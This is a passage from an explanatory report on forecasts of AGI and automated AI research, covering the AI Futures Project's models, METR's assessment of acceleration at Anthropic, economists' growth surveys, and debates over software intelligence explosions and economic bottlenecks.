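The group's full model simulates how AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks, how that speeds up research, and how fast laboratories add computing power and staff. The excess doubles faster as AI takes over the last tasks, which is one reason Kokotajlo's final forecast is earlier than the simple calculation suggests.

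A second version of the model uses a curve that the AI Futures Project fits between the leading laboratory's annual revenue and the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many AI tests. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and in August the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecaster guesses a laboratory's annual revenue when it first has an Automated Coder, then works out the date from that. The group expects revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between five- and sevenfold, so a guess that is ten times too low makes the date 14 to 17 months too early.

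This version's forecast date depends on deployment frictions, which is odd because they don't make the models any worse at coding. If hospitals and banks couldn't get AI to work and bought less of it, the date would move later.

The oldest version extrapolates METR's measurements of task length. Suppose an Automated Coder needs to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model managed just over three hours in the spring of 2026, so task length must double about 9.3 times. At four months per doubling, that takes about three years, until mid-2029. Requiring three-year tasks adds another six months. The group now gives this method less weight because nobody knows which task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite length does. People also disagree about whether the doublings will keep getting faster,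 which can change the date by years.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three versions gave him nearly the same date. That is mildly reassuring, but he chose the inputs to all of them. He and his colleagues admit that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing the inputs.

Their final forecasts in August differed a good deal.

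| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland added time for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, which the model doesn't treat separately. An earlier model predicted a similar milestone in December 2028, when Lifland's own median was 2030. Lifland now thinks the later date looks better. Halstead thought unreliable judgement or unwanted behaviour in AI systems might hold back coding even as technical skill improved.

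All these dates assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. The group explicitly adopted this condition in August, after finding that its members had been interpreting their forecasts differently. When the Automated Coder actually arrives also depends on whether governments or the companies themselves deliberately slow development. If there is a 30% chance that they slow it enough to prevent its arrival by November 2027, Kokotajlo's 50% becomes 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%. This adjustment matters because there are proposals in Congress for a pause or a ban. The condition excludes only deliberate delay, and the model does project how fast computing will grow. But a projection that assumes continued investment would be too optimistic if lenders pulled back.

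### The November revision

Three months later the group moved its dates sharply earlier, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying performance data, computing, staffing and surveys at the company, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

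Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They reran the model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress by that much. In half of these, a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, arrived by February 2027. The median date was later when they also required the speed-up in May to have been only 1.2 times. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. All of the group's forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

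Selecting simulations this way makes the result depend heavily on one uncertain measurement. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration at Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If AI is responsible for 80% of an acceleration of 1.4, it speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. Outsiders can't easily check which figure is best, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

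Anthropic's view is close to METR's. In its share-sale filing, the company says it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

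In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that AI explains most of the acceleration, though he had earlier largely endorsed METR's findings. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing as the main cause, but did not rule out faster growth in the computing used for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive would naturally give them more computers. Tadepalli expects growth in experiment computing to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI's help does.

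The reported speed-ups also look too high. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said AI made their work as much as 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, and suspects few of the researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing or 40% of its staff. By the same calculation, this implies that AI makes each researcher about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. These figures probably understate AI's total effect, because OpenAI's question compared the newest AI with an older model rather than with no AI. Tadepalli also thinks the true speed-up is somewhat higher.

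Tadepalli also objects that METR studied AI that helps with AI research, where data and tests are plentiful. An AI that outdoes experts in every field may be held up by the need for data that only slow, real-world work in those fields can supply. The METR findings therefore support an early date for automated AI research much better than they support an early date for AGI.

### What economists expect

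Economists usually account for the blockers more carefully, though they tend to forecast growth rather than the date of AGI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that the central problem with most predictions is that they confuse what AI will be able to do with what it will do to the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked 69 academic economists, 52 AI experts from AI companies and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the two separately.

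Respondents read three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that handles half of day-long freelance programming jobs. In the moderate one, it can do almost all five-day jobs and run partly independent laboratories. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The descriptions cover ability, not adoption, and an ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%.

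These numbers are surprisingly high given how little growth the respondents expect. The median respondent in every group predicted annual US growth of 2.5%, compared with standard forecasts of about 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. In the rapid scenario, experts expected growth of around 4% and economists expected 3.5%. In that scenario, the economists also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of the fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI.

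According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the same study, growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the US economy 25% larger by 2050. The United States last grew that fast over a full decade between 1992 and 2001, so the economists were predicting very good but not unprecedented growth.

In their written explanations, they cited many of the blockers in the earlier sections, including the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, the years it takes to build power stations and data centres, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought an ageing population and trade wars would offset part of AI's contribution.

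Karger and colleagues then asked whether the experts disagreed mainly about AI's abilities or about its effects. A forecaster's expected growth rate is

expected growth = Σ (chance of scenario × growth in that scenario).

Suppose an economist gives the rapid scenario a 14% chance and expects growth of 3.5% in it and 2.3% otherwise, which averages to about 2.5%. Raising the chance to 40% lifts the average to 2.8%. Keeping the chance at 14% but expecting 7% growth in the rapid scenario, the top of the economists' 80% range for 2050, lifts it to 3.0%. In the economists' actual answers, too, disagreement about the long run came more from differing beliefs about the effects of very capable AI than from differing beliefs about how soon it will arrive.

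This result is compatible with the Anthropic survey, although the two seem to conflict. In that survey, the company's staff and the public differed over AI's abilities but linked those abilities to job losses in much the same way. Anthropic compared two very different groups, while Karger and colleagues found that the differences between their groups were small compared with the differences within each group. Karger and colleagues also described the same future AI to everyone, which left less room to disagree about what it can do.

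Even a correct date for AGI would leave economic growth highly uncertain. When the economists assumed that AI would surpass people at most tasks, their 80% range for growth in 2050 still ran from 1% to 7%.

### Multiplying the odds

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders tried to count the blockers one by one in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They list ten conditions that must all be met by 2043 and estimate the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have been met.

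| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| AI costs less than $25 for an hour of human-level work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
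| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The five technical conditions multiply to about 1.1% and the other five to about 38%. Together they give 0.4%.

The calculation helps correct easy optimism, because someone who is 90% confident about each of ten necessary steps should be only 35% confident about all of them (0.9¹⁰). It also shows how each blocker affects the estimate, which the medians from LEAP and Metaculus don't. For instance, robots are irrelevant if AGI means only non-physical work, and removing the requirement for them raises the estimate to 0.7%.

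Critics object that the steps aren't independent, because success at the early ones should make the later ones much more likely. If researchers had already invented AI that learns faster than people, investors would put far more money into chips and power, and the AI could help to design robots and cut its own running costs. But each of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's probabilities already assumes success at the earlier steps, so multiplying them is correct however closely the steps are connected. The objection is really that they set the later probabilities too low. Estimating the fifth, for example, is hard because it requires imagining a world in which four unlikely steps have already succeeded.

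If each of the five technical steps had an 85% chance given the ones before it, the chance of completing all five would be 44%. With the chances of war, regulation and the other factors unchanged, the final estimate would be 17% instead of 0.4%.

A forecast can also list steps as necessary when they aren't. AI that learned more slowly than people might still do their work, because a company needs to train it only once before making copies. More efficient models would need fewer new chips. Multiplying the probabilities of the listed steps leaves out these alternative routes, each of which raises the overall probability of AGI.

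On the other hand, the forecast looks too optimistic about funding. The 5% chance of a derailing depression covers only a severe general slump, and AI companies could lose their funding without one. The 0.4% is a poor estimate of the chance of AGI by 2043, but the list is still useful for finding where two forecasters disagree.

### Whose forecasts have held up

Nobody can yet check forecasts of AGI against outcomes, but forecasters have also predicted test scores, revenue and growth. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared such predictions, including his own, with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026.

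| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
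| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company heads were only slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, things they promised within six months generally took six to eighteen months. Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. He also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open mathematical problem by the end of 2027.

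*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, did well by comparison. The group estimates that events have moved at 70–90% of the speed it described, although it is assessing its own scenario. The scenario's revenue figure was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd may have been too optimistic about revenue. His median forecast for the leading laboratories' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $131 billion by the end of October.

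Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on another survey, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was nearly right, at 40% against a result of 40.7%. The median was even further below the result on a test of using ordinary computer programs (60% against 72.6%) and on a test of hacking skill (62% against 82%).

Expertise has helped forecasters less than one might hope. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament on threats to humanity, including AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on the short-run questions. Both groups beat educated members of the public, but neither beat simple algorithms. AI researchers have a poor record even in their own field. According to 80,000 Hours, they predicted in 2022 that AI would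 be able to write simple Python code by about 2027, but it could do so by 2023 or 2024.

These results justify moving the older surveys' dates earlier, but it is hard to know by how much. Scores on a fixed set of problems are much easier to forecast than AGI, and someone who predicts next year's scores correctly may still be wrong about what they lead to. The LEAP experts had already seen much of this progress when they gave 2050. In the same survey, they expected AI to take until 2030 to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks. At a doubling time of four months, Mythos's three hours in the spring would become eight in the autumn of 2026.

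Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on national output and employment by now. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. The prediction is less impressive from those who had expected weaker AI. AI became far more capable than they expected and still had little effect on the economy, so they must have underestimated the blockers too.

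## Could AI remove its own blockers?

AI has improved enormously in two years, but most of the blockers remain. If AI can take over AI research, connect itself to old software and plan an organisation's work, the blockers should weaken as it gets better. If it can't, they will determine how quickly its potential is realised, however capable the models become. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks this question largely explains why economists and AI optimists forecast such different growth, since economists treat bottlenecks in production as serious constraints.

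Automating AI research itself is the crucial case for the date of AGI. Erdil, whose median for remote-work automation was 2045, thinks the popular arguments for dates much less than ten years away depend on a sudden speed-up from automated research, and doubts that it will happen.

### Software that improves software

A software-only singularity is a proposed feedback loop in which AI improves AI software ever faster without a matching growth in chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, set it out roughly as follows:

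1. A company builds AI that can do all the work of its human researchers.
2. It runs as many copies as its chips allow. If K is the computing power available, A is the efficiency of the software and c is what one copy needs, it can run A × K / c copies.
3. The copies discover better algorithms, which raises A.
4. The same chips can now run more copies, which look for further improvements.

Each doubling of A gives the company twice as many researchers at no extra cost. But the easiest improvements come first, so each doubling takes more research than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, take 27 months. If each takes 20% longer, ten doublings take 13 years.

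### Erdil's objections

Erdil's first objection is that AI research is messier than coding. Describing it as writing programs and reasoning about results leaves out most of the detail of a real workplace. Automating it may therefore be hardly easier than automating remote work in general, in which case the loop couldn't start much before AGI.

Greenblatt's own tests from early 2026 partly support this. He reports in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects where they could write tests and keep correcting their mistakes. On an AI research task that involved improving something people had already optimised well, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. Models have improved since,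 but Greenblatt thought this kind of judgement was improving substantially more slowly than other skills.

Running more copies of an AI doesn't help with a step that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates progress that makes AI cheaper to run from progress that lets it do more of the research. An intelligence explosion that relied only on cheaper copies would soon be limited by how fast the remaining human researchers could work.

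Erdil also argues that experiments need computing power and data. A million automated researchers would have to share the chips that a few thousand people use now. Many of the most important software advances seem to work only in very large models, so researchers with a fixed stock of chips might stop finding them.

This last point is probably the strongest, because even a supporter of the loop accepts much of it. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes that if software improved only half as fast once training runs stopped growing, this could "very plausibly" prevent the explosion.

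### How much can one scarce input hold back?

The argument about experiments can be written as a formula. Let I be the amount of intelligence at work and P the other input it needs. In AI research P is computing power for experiments, and in the wider economy it is physical inputs such as machines and buildings. Both are 1 today. If

output = 1 / (0.5/I + 0.5/P),

then ten times the intelligence with the same P gives 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 1.8 times the output. Unlimited intelligence gives exactly twice the output, because the term 0.5/P never shrinks. Economists call inputs like these complements.

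A more general version lets one input replace the other more easily:

output = (0.5 × I^ρ + 0.5 × P^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Setting ρ to −1 gives the first formula, and values closer to 0 mean easier replacement. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), instead. The table shows output when P stays at 1.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the intelligence | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
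|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

The value of ρ makes a modest difference at first but a very large one later. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives estimates from the wider economy ranging from about −1.2 to −0.15. If these values held for AI research, automated researchers could speed up software progress by at most about 2-fold at −1.2 and 100-fold at −0.15, however many there were. Epoch AI used an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which implies a limit of about 6-fold.

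Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher ceiling in AI research. The economic studies cover cases in which the ratio of workers to equipment changed about twofold, whereas a software explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. The studies also measure the effect of adding more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if all their colleagues were as good as the best one. Automated researchers could also design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. And when algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments, so P isn't really fixed. Forethought's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which would leave the early stages of an explosion almost unaffected.

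Over the past decade, the number of experiments the world can run at close to the size of the biggest models has fallen, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI computing. Progress in algorithms doesn't seem to have slowed. This weakens the sceptic's reply that these are the experiments that matter and that better algorithms don't make them more plentiful.

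Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily computing and researchers can substitute for each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014–2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee, as would be expected if the two were easy to substitute. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, well above anything in the table. Whitfill and Wu then counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power. These had become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate fell to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

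So the same 27 yearly observations support opposite conclusions. The observations are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every laboratory in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption determines the number of near-frontier experiments, which the second estimate needs to measure.

### Bottlenecks that may be too weak to matter

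Greenblatt accepts that a shortage of computing slows research, but expects faster staff to keep helping. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he estimates that

speed of progress in algorithms = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45.

If AI let staff do everything four times as fast with the same computing power, algorithms would improve about 2.1 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes roughly a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster staff wouldn't affect, so overall progress would be about 1.8 times as fast. The exponents in this calculation are guesses, and he also finds 0.3 and 0.7 plausible for staff, which would make overall progress about 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast.

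Like the bottom row of the table, the formula has no upper limit, but Greenblatt relies on it only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. To make algorithms improve ten times as fast, staff would have to work about 66 times as fast, which is outside that range. Greenblatt's estimate is therefore stronger evidence for a large acceleration than for a singularity.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters take a similar position. They agree that research is short of computing and data, but think these shortages are too mild to prevent fast growth. They also expect that companies close to automating AI research will be close to having robots that can build and run power plants, chip factories and mines. Such robots would remove the physical blockers too, but this prediction is much bolder, because robots need practice in the real world and the first robot-run chip factory would still need machines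 from today's suppliers.

Fast progress may not require a software-only singularity. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. The METR model's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, even if AI never fully automates coding or develops superhuman research judgement. But it assumes that computing power keeps growing at current rates, so it would give a later date if investors stopped paying for new data centres.

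Data could be another bottleneck. Today's models learned AI research from millions of articles and programs written by people, and there will be no comparable collection for methods that AI invents. Forethought expects this to slow every step of an explosion by a similar proportion. If each doubling in the earlier example took 50% longer, the thousandfold improvement would take 40 months instead of 27, but each doubling would still be faster than the last.

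Forethought also thinks automated researchers could invent a way of learning that needs no more examples than a person does. AI could then learn most jobs from a few months of ordinary workplace data. Forethought argues that learning methods transfer between subjects better than trained models do. For example, the AlphaZero program used the same method to master both chess and Go, though a model trained on chess is no good at Go. But Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research isn't enough to produce AI that outdoes people in every field. No company has yet fully automated its research, so there is no direct evidence either way.

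The two sides' probabilities are closer than you would expect from their arguments. Erdil calls his own objections "not very strong". He gives about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithms will improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of computing no more than doubles. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will deliver a 100,000-fold gain in less than a year. At the recent rate of about 3.5-fold a year, that gain would take about nine years, so both probabilities are for a speed-up of roughly tenfold.

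### Weak links in the economy

Even a software explosion would leave most physical work to be done. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply the formula for complements to the whole economy. They divide it into intelligence work, which people could do remotely, and physical work, which needs a person or machine on site. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they take. As AI gets better and cheaper, each further improvement adds less to output, because physical work limits it. Kording and Marinescu call this "intelligence saturation".

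The physical side of the economy grows slowly. The price of using AI for a given task has been halving about every six months, while the price of the average industrial robot took thirty years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000. Körding and Marinescu add in *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* that American manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take an average of 25.6 months to complete. A reader objected that AI could design robots and the factories to make them. It could, but if each generation of robot factories took two years to build and doubled the number of robots, there would be only 32 times as many robots after ten years, which would be extraordinary growth for manufacturing but very slow for software.

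Kording and Marinescu take their baseline elasticity from research on workers and machines in American factories. Epoch AI's figure of 0.7 comes from an earlier version of the same research. Economists have therefore used one estimate from manufacturing to predict both how AI laboratories will work and how the whole economy will respond to AI, and it may be wrong for both.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, reach similar conclusions by treating production as a chain of tasks that is only as strong as its weakest links. They ask what would happen if AI did some of the tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs and σ is the elasticity of substitution, then

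output is multiplied by (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of US output. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only 2%. Jones and Tonetti assume that all cognitive work makes up a third of the economy. Infinite productivity in that work would raise output by 50% at the same σ, and by 238% if σ were 0.75. At 0.3, the value they prefer, the gain would be just under 20%, or about $6 trillion a year in the United States.

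These calculations hold the list of automated tasks fixed, but better AI would add to it. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas, which allow more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Growth then becomes explosive before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. When 5% of tasks can never be automated, doing the other 95% infinitely well multiplies output by only 3.6 at their preferred σ.

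The historical evidence behind the simulations is weaker than their logic. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks companies had automated since 1950, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines improved at their tasks by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people did. If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

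Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider. The disagreement is partly about AI's capabilities. An AI that could do every task, including physical ones, would leave no weak links, and Jones and Tonetti's model would then predict explosive growth. AGI could arrive well before such an AI, because it needs to do only non-physical work.

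### Software flaws and mathematical proofs

In 2026 AI became very good at finding security flaws in software and at proving theorems, but the results were very different. In tests he described for Redwood Research, Greenblatt found AI agents quite good at discovering and exploiting flaws on their own. But software becomes safer only when somebody fixes the flaws, and AI can speed up finding them much more easily than fixing them.

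A program's maintainer, often a volunteer, has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, repair it without breaking anything else and release a new version, which users then have to install. If the maintainers can deal with 20 reports a month, an AI that sends them 500 instead of 50 doesn't make the program any safer. AI can draft and test repairs, which should shrink part of this blocker. But a maintainer who accepts repairs unread may let in new flaws, and AI can't make users such as hospitals install the new version.

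The same delay can help attackers, who need only one unrepaired flaw and don't need anyone's permission to exploit it. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links in general delay the benefits of AI but may bring the harm sooner, because damaging one link can be enough to break the chain.

Mathematics had few such delays, so greater AI ability produced results almost immediately. An AI can write a proof in a formal language, and a program can then check every step. Failed attempts use only computing time, and other mathematicians can use a proven theorem without waiting for installation or approval. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but this is usually far less work than finding the proof.

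The economy won't necessarily respond as quickly. In a debate recorded before the recent proofs, Erdil told Matthew Barnett, then a colleague at Epoch AI, that mathematics is one input to a process with probably "hundreds of bottlenecks", so automating it would not by itself produce a flood of new technologies. He also admitted that he had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics. The two statements are consistent, and AI's small economic effect so far fits both.

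The parts of the economy most like mathematics are those where a computer can easily check the result and a failed attempt does no harm. Moving old code to a new system is one example, if the company has thorough tests, and planning delivery routes is another. Advertising can also change quickly because a company can try several advertisements and drop the failures, even though no program can reliably tell a good one from a bad one. Medicine, construction and much of government are more like repairing software flaws. AI can produce a diagnosis or a building plan in minutes, but other people have to check it, take responsibility for it and carry it out. Jobs that can be done remotely may belong to either group. A lawyer can draft a contract from home, for example, but the other side still has to agree to it.

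AI research includes both easily checked work and work that is slow and expensive to check. An agent can test within minutes whether a program runs faster and still gives the same answers, but finding out whether a new training method improves the largest models may take weeks on thousands of chips. Greenblatt expects AIs that are extremely good at the easily checked work to speed up research moderately, after which laboratories would quickly run into another limit. In early 2026 he put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little below 30%, about twice his previous estimate.
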